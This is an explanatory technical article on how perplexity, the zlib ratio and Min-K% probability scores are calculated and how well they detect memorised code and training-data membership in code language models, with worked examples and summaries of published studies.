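# Whether perplexity, zlib entropy and Min-K% probability can identify memorised code in language models

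## What does it mean for a language model to have memorised code?

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Models that write software learn from very large collections of source code, much of it from public repositories. They later reproduce some of that code word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Perplexity, zlib entropy and Min-K% probability are scores that help to detect memorisation from outside the model. Perplexity and Min-K% probability each condense the model's probabilities for a text into one number. Zlib entropy is the size of the text after compression, and it helps to correct such a number when the text is simple.

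People use the scores to guess from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, which is called membership inference, and to pick memorised passages out of the model's own output. Neither use requires access to the training data, which is typically proprietary.

### Tokens and probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the text so far. A model might split the Python line `for i in range(10):` into seven tokens with the probabilities below. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

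| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| `for` | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| `i` | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| `in` | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| `range` | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| `(` | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| `10` | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| `):` | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The product of the probabilities is about 0.001, so a model that picked tokens at random with these odds would write this line about once in a thousand tries. Over hundreds of tokens, the product becomes too small to work with. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum, here about −6.9, or −0.98 per token. The loss is this average with its sign flipped, 0.98. A low loss means the model finds the text predictable. The tokens `for` and `10` account for more than three quarters of the total here because the programmer had a real choice at those points. Python's grammar almost forces the `in`, so it adds little.

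The model uses the same probabilities to generate text. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely next token, so a prompt either produces a given continuation or doesn't. Under random sampling, the continuation has some probability of appearing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this the generation probability, which is the product of the continuation's token probabilities after a given prompt.

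### In the training data, reproducible, or merely predictable

Someone who says a model "memorised my code" could mean that the code was in the training data (it is a member), that the model can reproduce it (it is memorised), or that the model gives it a high probability (it is predictable). If code is memorised, a copy of it must have been in the training data, and the model must give it a fairly high probability after the right prompt. But code can be a member, or predictable, without being memorised. A score such as the loss measures only predictability, so it can't show on its own that code was memorised.

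Two studies suggest that language models rarely reproduce a file that occurs only once in their training data. The code-hosting company GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions that its completion tool, Copilot, had made to employees during an internal trial. A filter kept those that shared a run of at least 60 words and symbols with the training code. After removing repeats and sorting the rest by hand, GitHub counted 41 real recitations. None came from code that occurred in fewer than 10 files, and 35 came from code in more than 100. Copilot was trained on each file only once, so an ordinary file with no copies was a member of the training data but was never recited in the trial. Ordinary use is a weak test of what a model can be made to produce. In a stronger test, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted models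 with the openings of passages from their own training data. The models reproduced some passages that had only a few copies, but rarely, and the rate rose steadily with the number of copies.

A licence header is a different case. Copilot once offered to start an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had occurred some 700,000 times in its training data. Nobody could work out a licence's wording from general knowledge of programming, so the model must have memorised it. But this doesn't show that any particular file with that header was in the training data, since the model would produce the same header without it. Such text makes up much of what code models reproduce. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, drew 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, and classified a sample of 381 memorised snippets.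 Licence or copyright text appeared in 216 of them. How often a snippet occurred in the training data correlated strongly with how often the model produced it (a rank correlation of 0.804).

If a programmer writes a new loop that opens a file, strips each line and appends it to a list, any competent code model will give it a high probability and may even complete it exactly, although that loop is in no training set. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of completion reconstruction, in which the model fills in a pattern it has learned, such as a numbered list of hexadecimal values. The paper found reconstruction more often in code than in prose. GitHub set aside 144 of its 185 distinct matches on similar grounds, including repetitive sequences, the Greek alphabet and standard ways of calling a library. The company was judging its own product,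 but it published the matches so that others could sort them differently.

Experiments indicate roughly how much apparent memorisation is of this last kind. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to two models of similar size. The one trained on the passages completed 40% of them, while GPT-2, which had different training data, completed about 6%. Cooper and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages from before a model's training cutoff (members) with passages from after it (non-members). With 10-token continuations, the model exactly reproduced 7.54% of members, and the expected rate for non-members was 1.84%, about a quarter of that. With 50-token continuations, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. Long exact matches are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than short ones, at least in prose.

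For code, the background rate can be even higher. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on Python functions from a late stage of its training. The model completed 1.6% of them nearly word for word, but a version from before that stage already completed 1.2%. Meeus and colleagues suggest two explanations: the earlier version had been trained on near-identical code elsewhere, or the functions were boilerplate that anyone could predict. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two, but under either explanation, most of the 1.6% did not result from the training stage under test.

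### Definitions of memorisation

The simplest definition is verbatim memorisation, in which the model generates a string that also occurs in its training data. Yang and colleagues set a minimum of six identical lines to exclude trivial matches, since a snippet like `a = 1` appears in many programs.

Discoverable memorisation also fixes the prompt. The tester gives the model the true beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage correctly. Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding and required an exact match over the next 50 tokens. Their largest model succeeded on 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and on 65% when given 450, so a failure with a short prompt doesn't rule out memorisation. They had deliberately filled the test set with duplicated text, so neither figure is an estimate for the training data as a whole. The survey *Undesirable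 Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts discoverable memorisation with extractable memorisation, where the prompt need not come from the training data, which is closer to an outsider's position.

Counterfactual memorisation asks what difference the passage made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

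mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly. To estimate it they trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Near-identical notices about stock options scored about 0.04, because a model that lacked one of them had plenty of others to learn from. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. This is the definition that best separates memorised from predictable, and it is also the least usable. It takes many training runs, and, as *SoK* (2023) points out, the result describes a type of model on average and not any single model. Meeus and colleagues settled for an approximation when they used the earlier version of their model as the one "without x".

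### Copies that are not identical

So far "the code" has meant a fixed string, but programmers copy code and then edit it. Software engineers sort the results into four types of code clone, which Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, set out with examples. Take this function as the original:

```python
def biggest(xs):
    m = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > m:
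            m = x
    return m
```

| Clone type | What may differ | A clone of `biggest` |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Layout and comments | The fourth line becomes `if x>m:  # new maximum` |
| Type 2 | Also names and literal values | `biggest`, `xs` and `m` become `top`, `scores` and `best` |
| Type 3 | Also some statements | A new line, `if not xs: return None`, follows the `def` |
| Type 4 | Everything except what the code does | The whole body becomes `return max(xs)` |

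Types 1 and 2 are precisely defined, but Types 3 and 4 are fuzzy because researchers disagree about how much similarity is enough to count, as Svajlenko and Roy (2020) acknowledge in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*. Roy and Cordy mention an experiment in which three experts disagreed over more than 60% of the clones that software had flagged. Even Type 1 needs care in Python, because indentation affects what the code does. Moving `return m` inside the loop, for example, makes the function stop after the first item.

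This affects what counts as a member. Most detection methods assume that a text is a member only if it occurs in the training data exactly. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, object that a data collector could then escape detection by reformatting the code before training, and argue for a definition based on clone types. Cooper and colleagues also count near-duplicates as members. A "non-member" whose Type 1 clone was in the training data is also a poor example of unseen code, and it is hardly a false alarm if the model gives it a high probability. A later section considers whether a model can reproduce the logic of a function in different words, which Meeus and colleagues call functional memorisation.

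### Who needs to know

Different people need different evidence of memorisation. An owner of licensed code who objects to the training itself needs evidence of membership, even if the model never reproduces a line. An owner who objects to copies in the output needs evidence of reproduction. For example, Yang and colleagues found that CodeParrot output a function from a repository under the Apache licence. People who run benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for comparing models) mostly care about membership, since a model that trained on the test problems may get an inflated score even if it can't reproduce them.

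Privacy auditors care about both whether a model reproduces its training data and whether a given example was in that data (membership). The 20,000 CodeParrot outputs leaked 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 secret keys that matched the training data exactly. But according to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), audits usually test for membership, because this requires no change to how the model is trained.

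### From a score to a verdict

A tester turns scores into classifications by picking a threshold and flagging everything on the member-like side of it. Suppose a tester has ten functions, five members and five non-members, and computes the loss of each, treating low loss as member-like.

| Loss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
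| Member? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The member at 0.3 might contain a common licence header, the non-member at 0.4 might be a routine loop, and the member at 1.6 might be an unusual one-off file. With a threshold of 1.0, the tester catches three of the five members (a true positive rate of 60%) and wrongly flags two of the five non-members (a false positive rate of 40%). With a stricter threshold of 0.35, the tester catches one member and flags no non-members.

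The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Here, the member has the lower loss in 17 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.68. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

The true positive rate at 5% false positives is the share of members caught when the threshold wrongly flags 5% of non-members. With only five non-members, the false positive rate moves in steps of 20%, so staying within 5% means allowing no false positives. The test then catches one member in five, a true positive rate of 20%. If the routine loop had scored 0.2 instead of 0.4, the AUC would fall only to 0.64, but the true positive rate would fall to zero, because a non-member would then have the most member-like score in the set.

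Real tests fail in this way. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried a plain loss threshold on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time on a balanced sample. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most accurate, it was right 48% of the time. They consider false positive rates of 3% to 40% too high to be useful in practice and recommend 0.1% or less, so 5% is a lenient standard. A 5% rate is a bigger problem when members are rare. If 10 files in 1,000 are members, a test that catches 20% of members at 5% false positives will flag two members and about 50 non-members.

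The tester must also choose a threshold without knowing which of the files under test are members. Cooper and colleagues set it using known non-members of the same kind as the code under test, such as files written after the model's training cutoff. To hold false positives to 5%, the tester scores 99 such files, ranks them from most to least member-like, and flags a new file only if its score is more member-like than the fifth file's. Five known non-members would be too few to flag any file at that level. The 5% rate holds only if the comparison files are unseen and otherwise resemble the files under test. It also applies only to false positives, so a file that falls short of the threshold may still be a member, or even memorised, in a way that this prompt and score don't detect.

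## How are perplexity, the zlib ratio and Min-K% probability calculated?

A Python function on a single line is enough to show how each score works:

```python
def add(a, b): return a + b
```

Li and colleagues use the same line to illustrate detection methods. Suppose a model splits it into ten tokens and assigns them the probabilities below. The numbers are invented, and a real model might split the line differently.

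| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| `add` | 0.02 | −3.912 |
| `(` | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| `a` | 0.30 | −1.204 |
| `,` | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| `b` | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| `):` | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| `return` | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| `a` | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| `+ b` | 0.90 | −0.105 |

The log-probabilities add up to −6.93, and `add` accounts for more than half of that. The second `a` is much more likely than the first because it follows the parameter list and the function's name.

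### Loss and perplexity

For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it,

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

perplexity = exp(loss)

The example has a loss of 6.93 / 10 = 0.693 and a perplexity of 2.0. The model's average uncertainty at each position was therefore the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. Low values suggest membership. Perplexity always rises with the loss, so the two rank texts in the same order and have the same AUC. Papers often treat them as one method.

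The idea of using the loss to guess membership comes from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, who were writing about machine learning in general. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so an example with a high loss is probably not one of them. Their simplest attack requires a loss that can never exceed some maximum B. The attacker looks up the loss on an example and guesses "non-member" with probability loss / B. The attacker therefore says "non-member" for a share of the real non-members equal to their average loss divided by B, and for a share of the members equal to the members' average loss divided by B. The difference between the two shares measures the attacker's success:

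advantage = (average loss on unseen examples − average loss on training examples) / B

The attack's success is therefore limited by how much the model overfits, that is, how much better it does on its training data than on new data. The formula does not apply directly to language models, because a token's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero and its loss has no maximum. Testers of language models use a fixed threshold instead. But the formula still suggests that the attack will be difficult, because large language models overfit very little on average. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) report in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. They searched for memorised passages anyway, because they thought a few could be exceptions to the average.

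Two practical choices affect the result, and the first is what comes before the code. A model has no context for predicting the first token, so some testers put a special start token in front. Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, a study of whether such scores can tell older Python functions from newer ones, use the first token only as context and begin the sum at the second. Leaving out `def` would make no difference here, because its loss happens to equal the average. The text before the function in its file can matter more. A comment such as `# add two numbers` would make the name `add` much easier to predict. A tester who cuts a function out of its file measures how predictable it is without that context, although the model may have been trained on it together with the rest of the file.

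The other choice is how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose it treated `+` and `b` as separate tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.947. Their product is still 0.9, so the probability of the whole line doesn't change. But the tester now divides 6.93 by 11 instead of 10, and the perplexity falls from 2.0 to 1.88. Perplexities from models with different token vocabularies are therefore not directly comparable. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of how models learn grammar, reports a similar problem with verbs. After the early stages of training, singular verbs that took two tokens always had a higher average log-probability than plural forms that took one. Using the total log-probability instead has the opposite drawback, because longer texts usually have lower totals.

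### The zlib ratio

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced the zlib ratio after perplexity alone proved unreliable. They generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 and examined those with the lowest perplexity. Many were not memorised, and most of these repeated the same string over and over. After a few repetitions, a model can easily predict the next one, even if the text was not in its training data.

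A compression program also does well on such text. The zlib library replaces a sequence of characters that has already occurred with a short reference to the earlier occurrence, and gives frequent characters shorter codes where that saves space. The zlib entropy is thus a rough measure of how repetitive a text is. Dividing the loss by it gives

zlib ratio = loss / zlib entropy

A low ratio suggests membership, because the model finds the text predictable although zlib cannot compress it much.

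Ten copies of `add`, one per line, come to 279 characters, which zlib compresses to about 39 bytes. Ordinary code of the same length might compress to 160 bytes. If the model gave both texts the same loss, the repetitive one would have a ratio about four times higher, so it would look less like a member. The correction is limited because zlib detects repetition only within the text being tested. A line such as `if __name__ == "__main__":` occurs in a vast number of Python files, but zlib encodes it as new if it occurs only once in that text.

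Compression makes a single copy of `add` larger, from 27 characters to 35 bytes (280 bits). No sequence of three or more characters occurs twice, so zlib has nothing to replace, and its format adds a header, a checksum and a few control bits. For functions this short, the zlib entropy depends mostly on the number of characters, so it is a poor measure of how simple the code is. The zlib ratio of the example is 0.693 / 280 = 0.0025.

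Papers define the zlib ratio differently, so they might report different numbers for the same function and model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues use the perplexity in their account of the method, but use its logarithm, which is the loss, in their description of the experiments. Yang and colleagues also use the logarithm, Cao and colleagues use the perplexity, and Li and colleagues use the average log-probability, which is the loss with its sign flipped.

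| Source | Formula | Value for `add` | Member-like values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, method | perplexity / compressed bits | 0.0071 | Low |
| Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, experiments; Yang and colleagues | log of perplexity / compressed size | 0.0025 (size in bits) | Low |
| Cao and colleagues | perplexity / compressed length | 0.057 (length in bytes) | Low |
| Li and colleagues | average log-probability / compressed length | −0.020 (length in bytes) | High |

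Measuring compressed size in bytes instead of bits multiplies every score by eight, which changes the threshold needed but not the ranking. Using perplexity instead of loss as the numerator can change the ranking. For example, a longer function with a perplexity of 8 (a loss of 2.08) that compresses to 980 bits scores 0.0021 when loss is the numerator, so it looks more like a member than `add`, which scores 0.0025. When perplexity is the numerator, the longer function scores 0.0082 and looks less like a member than `add`, which scores 0.0071.

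The two versions differ most for very predictable text, where a tester would look for memorised code. As the loss approaches zero, the perplexity approaches 1. Losses of 0.1 and 0.01 differ by a factor of ten, but the corresponding perplexities, 1.11 and 1.01, differ by less than 10%. If all the texts are highly predictable to the model, dividing perplexity by compressed size therefore in effect ranks them by compressed size. Dividing the loss instead avoids this problem.

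### Why the zlib ratio depends on length

All the versions share another flaw. The loss is an average per token, but the compressed size is a total for the whole text. If code compresses to about c bits per token, then

zlib ratio ≈ loss / (c × N)

so the ratio falls as the text gets longer, even if the model finds every part of it equally predictable. Doubling the length roughly halves the ratio. In practice the effect may be a little weaker, because a longer text gives zlib more earlier material to refer back to, but it goes in the same direction. The longer text looks more like a member.

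Suppose that c is 16 bits per token. A 50-token function with a loss of 0.5 then has a ratio of 0.5 / 800 = 0.000625, and a 200-token function with a loss of 2.0 has the same ratio, 2.0 / 3,200. The long function is far harder for the model to predict, with a perplexity of 7.4 against 1.6, but by the zlib ratio the two are equally likely to be in the training data.

This matters little if all samples have the same length. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, who used the ratio to sort a model's output, generated exactly 256 tokens per sample. Yang and colleagues capped their outputs at 512 tokens. When N is fixed, the ratio varies only with the loss and with how well the text compresses, as intended.

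Functions taken from real repositories vary widely in length. If the members in a test are longer than the non-members, the zlib ratio will separate them to some extent even if the model has memorised nothing. If both groups have the same mix of lengths, the ratio will not systematically favour either, but length will still add noise. To reduce these effects, a tester can either compare functions only with others of similar length or divide the total loss by the total zlib size. For `add`, the total loss is 6.93, or 10 bits (6.93 / log 2), and dividing by the zlib size of 280 bits gives 0.036. This version has no built-in trend with length, apart from zlib's fixed overhead on short texts, but none of the four papers uses it.

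### Min-K% probability

Averaging over all tokens can hide the informative ones. In the example, six of the ten tokens have a probability of 0.8 or more, and the model would probably predict them well in any similar function. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposes using only the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. The hypothesis is that an unseen text tends to contain a few words with low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them.

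To calculate the score, a tester ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the K% with the lowest, and averages their log-probabilities:

Min-K% probability = (sum of the log-probabilities of the selected tokens) / (number of selected tokens)

With K = 20, the tester keeps only two of the ten tokens in the example: `add` (the function's name) and the first `a` (the name of its first parameter). The score is (−3.91 − 1.20) / 2 = −2.56. Scores closer to zero suggest membership. A later section considers why the method also tends to select names in real code.

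The choice of K determines how much of the text counts:

| K | Tokens used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | `add` | −3.91 |
| 20% | `add`, first `a` | −2.56 |
| 30% | `add`, first `a`, `def` | −1.94 |
| 50% | `add`, first `a`, `def`, first `b`, second `a` | −1.31 |
| 100% | All ten | −0.69 |

When k is 100%, the Min-K% score is the loss with its sign flipped. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on held-out data with one large model, found that 20 worked best, and used it in all their experiments. They chose it using Wikipedia text, so it may not be the best value for code. Cao and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 on Python functions.

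Min-K% probability changes more than the loss when a model has learned the hard parts of a text. If training on `add` had raised the probability of the function name from 0.02 to 0.5 and that of the first `a` from 0.3 to 0.9, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.26, while the Min-20% score would rise from −2.56 to −0.69. But the score is just as sensitive to an unusual name, which has nothing to do with membership. If the programmer had picked a name with a probability of 0.0005, the score would have been −4.40 instead of −2.56. So a larger change in the score doesn't guarantee that it separates members from non-members better.

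Shi and colleagues originally tested the three methods on Wikipedia articles about events. Min-K% probability had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity and 0.65 for the zlib ratio. The members were years older than the non-members, which can inflate the results (discussed in a later section).

The sign of the Min-K% score often causes confusion. The main formula in the paper by Shi and colleagues gives members high scores. The algorithm in their appendix flips the sign, so members get low scores, and it sums the selected values instead of averaging them. With that algorithm, `add` scores 5.12. The sum grows with the number of selected tokens, so longer texts tend to look less like members, the opposite of the bias in the zlib ratio.

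*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Min-K% probability to check that its test questions were not in the models' training data. It gives the averaged formula, in which high scores suggest membership, but then states that a score above the threshold means the text was not in the training data. If the calculation followed that description, every verdict would be reversed. Reversing a score turns an AUC of 0.68 into 0.32, so a reported AUC well below 0.5 may indicate this mistake.

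### Min-K%++

A probability of 0.3 can mean different things. It may be the highest that any token received at that position, or the model may have strongly expected something else. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, correct for this by comparing each token with the alternatives. For each position i they calculate

zᵢ = (log pᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ is the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability, and σᵢ is the corresponding standard deviation. The final score is the average of the lowest K% of the resulting token values, as in Min-K% probability. A high score again suggests that the text was in the training data.

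Take the first `a` in the example, with its probability of 0.3, and consider two invented situations:

- In one, the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over 14 other tokens, at 0.05 each. Then μ is −2.46, σ is 0.82 and z is +1.53. The model had no strong expectation, and `a` was its favourite.
- In the other, the model gives the whole 0.7 to `self`, the usual first parameter of a method in a class. Then μ is −0.61, σ is 0.39 and z is −1.53. The model expected `self` and was surprised.

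Min-K% probability uses the same value, −1.20, in both situations.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues derive the method from a mathematical argument about training. They argue that when a model learns a continuous distribution by maximising the probability of its training data, training examples should end up at or near local peaks, where any small change makes them less likely. They checked this on an image model by altering single pixels of training images, and in the examples they show, the original pixel value was the most probable. Tokens are discrete, so they cannot be changed by a small amount. Treating a token that is more probable than its alternatives as a peak is therefore an analogy, and only experiments can establish how well it holds for language models.

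Min-K%++ is of limited help when Min-K% probability fluctuates on short texts, although *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes it as a remedy. The formula puts tokens on a common scale, but the score of a ten-token function still depends on only two tokens.

The quantity μ is the negative of the predictive entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the entropy from each token's loss, so that a low loss counts for more where the model was uncertain. When the multiple is one, the result is the numerator of z with its sign flipped. The method also counts each distinct token only at its first occurrence, because repetition makes later occurrences easier to predict. In `add`, this would leave out the second `a`.

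### Comparisons with altered text, smaller models and parts of the text

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried three other corrections to perplexity, which researchers have since adapted to code. Low values suggest membership in all three.

Their lowercase ratio is the perplexity of the original text divided by its perplexity after conversion to lower case. If a model has memorised a text with unusual capitals, such as an error log, lowercasing should make the text much less predictable. `add` is already in lower case, so its ratio is exactly 1. Lowercasing can also make unseen code less predictable. For example, Python has a constant `True` but none called `true`, so the ratio may fall without any memorisation. Cao and colleagues use the perplexity of the lowercased text without comparing it with the original, so their measure is an ordinary perplexity on slightly altered code.

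Another correction uses a smaller model as the reference. A small model can learn common patterns but has less room to memorise rare passages, so a text that only the large model finds easy is suspicious. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues divide the loss of the largest GPT-2 model by the loss of a smaller one from the same family. Yang and colleagues do the same with two sizes of CodeParrot, in the hope of passing over licence headers, which both sizes know well, and finding program logic. Li and colleagues subtract instead of dividing:

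large-to-small ratio = loss of large model / loss of small model

reference score = loss of small model − loss of large model

A high reference score suggests membership, as does a low ratio, but the two can disagree. For example, if the large and small models have losses of 0.1 and 0.2 on one function, and 1.0 and 1.5 on another, the first function is more likely to be a member according to the ratio (0.50 against 0.67), but the second is more likely according to the reference score, which is the difference in loss (0.5 against 0.1).

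The remaining correction is for texts that are only partly memorised. A model may reproduce a memorised function and then generate new code, which raises the perplexity of the whole output. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues therefore slide a 50-token window along the text and take the lowest perplexity of any window. Yang and colleagues use windows of six lines, the shortest match they count as memorised, but average the perplexity over all windows.

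Averaging the windows' perplexities instead of taking the lowest largely defeats the purpose of using windows. For example, a 30-line output might have six memorised lines in the middle with a perplexity of 1.1, while the other lines have a perplexity of 5 and all lines have the same number of tokens. The lowest six-line window then has a perplexity of 1.1, which exposes the memorised passage. The average over all 25 windows is 3.8, close to the 3.7 for the whole output. Taking the minimum also has a drawback. A longer text has more windows, so one of them is more likely to be low by chance.

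Other methods compare the code with slightly edited versions of itself, or measure how its loss changes when it follows a piece of unseen code. A later section covers whether they do better.

### What access a tester needs

A tester needs only the probability that the model gives to each token of the text, not the model's weights. Researchers often call this grey-box access. Zhang, Sun and colleagues use that term, as does *Gap-K%* (2026), which presents a more recent detection method based on the same probabilities. Shi and colleagues call it black-box access, a term other researchers reserve for access to the generated text alone.

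| Score | What the model must return |
|---|---|
| Loss, perplexity, zlib ratio, Min-K% probability | The probability of each token in the text |
| Sliding-window perplexity | The same |
| Lowercase ratio | The same, for the original and the lowercased text |
| Large-to-small ratio | The same, from two models |
| Min-K%++ | The probabilities of all possible tokens at every position |

A model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it predicts the next one, so anyone who can run the model on their own machine has all the probabilities these measures need. Even Min-K%++ requires no extra run of the model.

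To calculate these scores for a commercial model, a tester needs an interface that accepts a text and returns the probabilities of its tokens. Shi and colleagues were able to score excerpts from books this way with GPT-3 in 2023. An interface that returns probabilities only for tokens the model generates can be used to rank the model's own output by perplexity, but not to test a given function directly.

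An interface may also list only the few most likely tokens at each position. In the example, that list would probably include `return` and `):`, but it could easily omit `add`, which has a probability of 0.02. The tester would then lack the value that contributes most to the loss and to Min-K% probability. If the interface returns only text, the tester can't calculate any of these scores and can only use methods that examine what the model writes.

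## Can the measures find memorised code among a model's own outputs?

A tester can rank thousands of a model's outputs by score and read only the top of the list. For code, the measures work best in this setting. The main evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who had the model's training data and could check the outputs against it.

The study examined CodeParrot and CodeParrot-small, a version with 110 million parameters. Both models were trained on the same collection of about 5 million Python files. Each generated 20,000 outputs, prompted only with a token that marks the start of a text. A clone-detection program then searched the training files for exact copies of passages from these outputs that were at least six lines long. An output counted as memorised if it contained one such passage, even if the rest was new.

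Yang and colleagues ranked the outputs by four of the scores described above and counted how many of the top 100 in each ranking were memorised. They did not test Min-K% probability.

| Memorised outputs in the top 100 | CodeParrot, 256 tokens | CodeParrot, 512 tokens | CodeParrot-small, 256 tokens | CodeParrot-small, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| zlib ratio | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
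| Large-to-small ratio | 100 | 79 | 97 | 98 |
| Sliding-window average | 74 | 24 | 86 | 36 |

About 57% of all CodeParrot outputs and 43% of all CodeParrot-small outputs contained memorised code, so 100 outputs picked at random would have included about 57 and 43 such outputs respectively. Luck can't explain a perfect score of 100 out of 100 (at a base rate of 57%, the odds are below one in a trillion trillion), but that score is only 1.75 times what random picking would achieve for the larger model and 2.3 times for the smaller one. The comparison is approximate, because the base rates are averages and longer outputs have more room for six copied lines.

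At 512 tokens, the sliding-window average did worse than random picking for both models, probably because windows with high perplexity heavily influence the average. Suppose the first half of one output is a memorised licence with a perplexity of 1.1 and the second half is new code with a perplexity of 8, while another output is all routine new code with a perplexity of 3. The average over windows is about 4.6 for the first output and 3 for the second, so the output with nothing memorised ranks higher. Ordinary perplexity averages logarithms instead, which gives 2.97 for the first and 3 for the second, so the output with the licence ranks slightly higher.

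### Beyond the top 100

The top 100 are 0.5% of the 20,000 outputs. CodeParrot produced roughly 11,400 memorised outputs, so even a perfect top 100 contains fewer than 1% of them. The experiment measures precision (the share of flagged outputs that are memorised) in the top 100, but gives almost no information about recall (the share of memorised outputs that the score finds). A score that put 100 memorised outputs first and ranked the other 19,900 at random would also get 100% precision there, with an AUC of 0.504.

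*CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) gives some figures from further down the list. It studied personal information in the output of Codex, the model then behind Copilot, but first tested its method on CodeParrot, with 1,200 outputs per trial. It scored each output by its most predictable stretch of ten tokens. One configuration started from the fifth of outputs with the lowest perplexity and barely changed its size. That fifth held 23% of the memorised outputs, compared with the 20% expected from a random fifth. This suggests that a perfect top 100 is a poor guide to the rest of the ranking. The result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, since ten tokens are far weaker evidence of memorisation than six lines, and the two studies cut the list at very different depths.

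Outside code, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports recall. It ranks sequences by perplexity before a model trains on them, to predict which ones the model will memorise. In one test on mathematical web pages, the top 1% of the ranking contained 39.1% of the sequences the model later memorised, and a classifier trained for the purpose found about twice as many. The task is different, but a recall figure for generated code would be much more informative than a top 100.

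### Mostly licences

Yang and colleagues found that, for CodeParrot-small at 256 tokens, all the memorised outputs that perplexity and the zlib ratio ranked highest were licence text. The large-to-small ratio did a little better, with 12% of its memorised content containing code logic, a category that includes import statements, method definitions and method calls.

This is partly because a model given an empty prompt tends to write the top of a file, where licences usually are. But models also seem to memorise licences unusually well. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) six code models on 25 Python repositories and prompted them with the first halves of 3,000 snippets. Licences were the most frequently memorised type by a large margin, although they made up only 0.7% of the snippets, or about 21.

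The zlib ratio does not move licences down the list, because their wording rarely repeats. Catal and colleagues also found that snippets which compress well were more likely to be memorised than complex ones. The zlib ratio ranks those snippets lower, so it may filter out some simple but memorised code along with the repetitive junk it is meant to remove.

CodeParrot had memorised plenty of code besides licences. Of the 381 distinct snippets in the sample that Yang and colleagues classified, 239 (63%) contained code logic. The comparison with the top 100 is rough, because the sample came from the larger model and included each snippet only once, however often the model repeated it. Still, someone looking for copied program logic would probably find more of it in random outputs than in the 100 with the lowest perplexity.

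Some of that code logic may not be memorised. Import statements appeared in 129 of the 381 snippets, and a competent model might write six conventional import lines without recalling any particular file. Yang and colleagues had no control model trained without the code. Meeus and colleagues used such a control, and it reproduced most of what their trained model did.

### Searching GitHub instead of the training data

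Nobody outside the company can check most models' outputs against the training data, and even public data may be too large to search for clones. Yang and colleagues faced both problems with InCoder (6 billion parameters), which Meta used internally, and StarCoder (15.5 billion). They generated 20,000 outputs from each model, took the top 100 by the large-to-small ratio, and searched GitHub for the code by hand. They found matches for 81 InCoder outputs and 75 StarCoder outputs. Of these, 73 from InCoder and 49 from StarCoder contained code logic, a far higher share than for CodeParrot-small.

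It is hard to say how much of this is due to the ratio, because Yang and colleagues checked only the top-ranked outputs and so had no base rate for comparison. For CodeParrot, the base rate alone was 57%.

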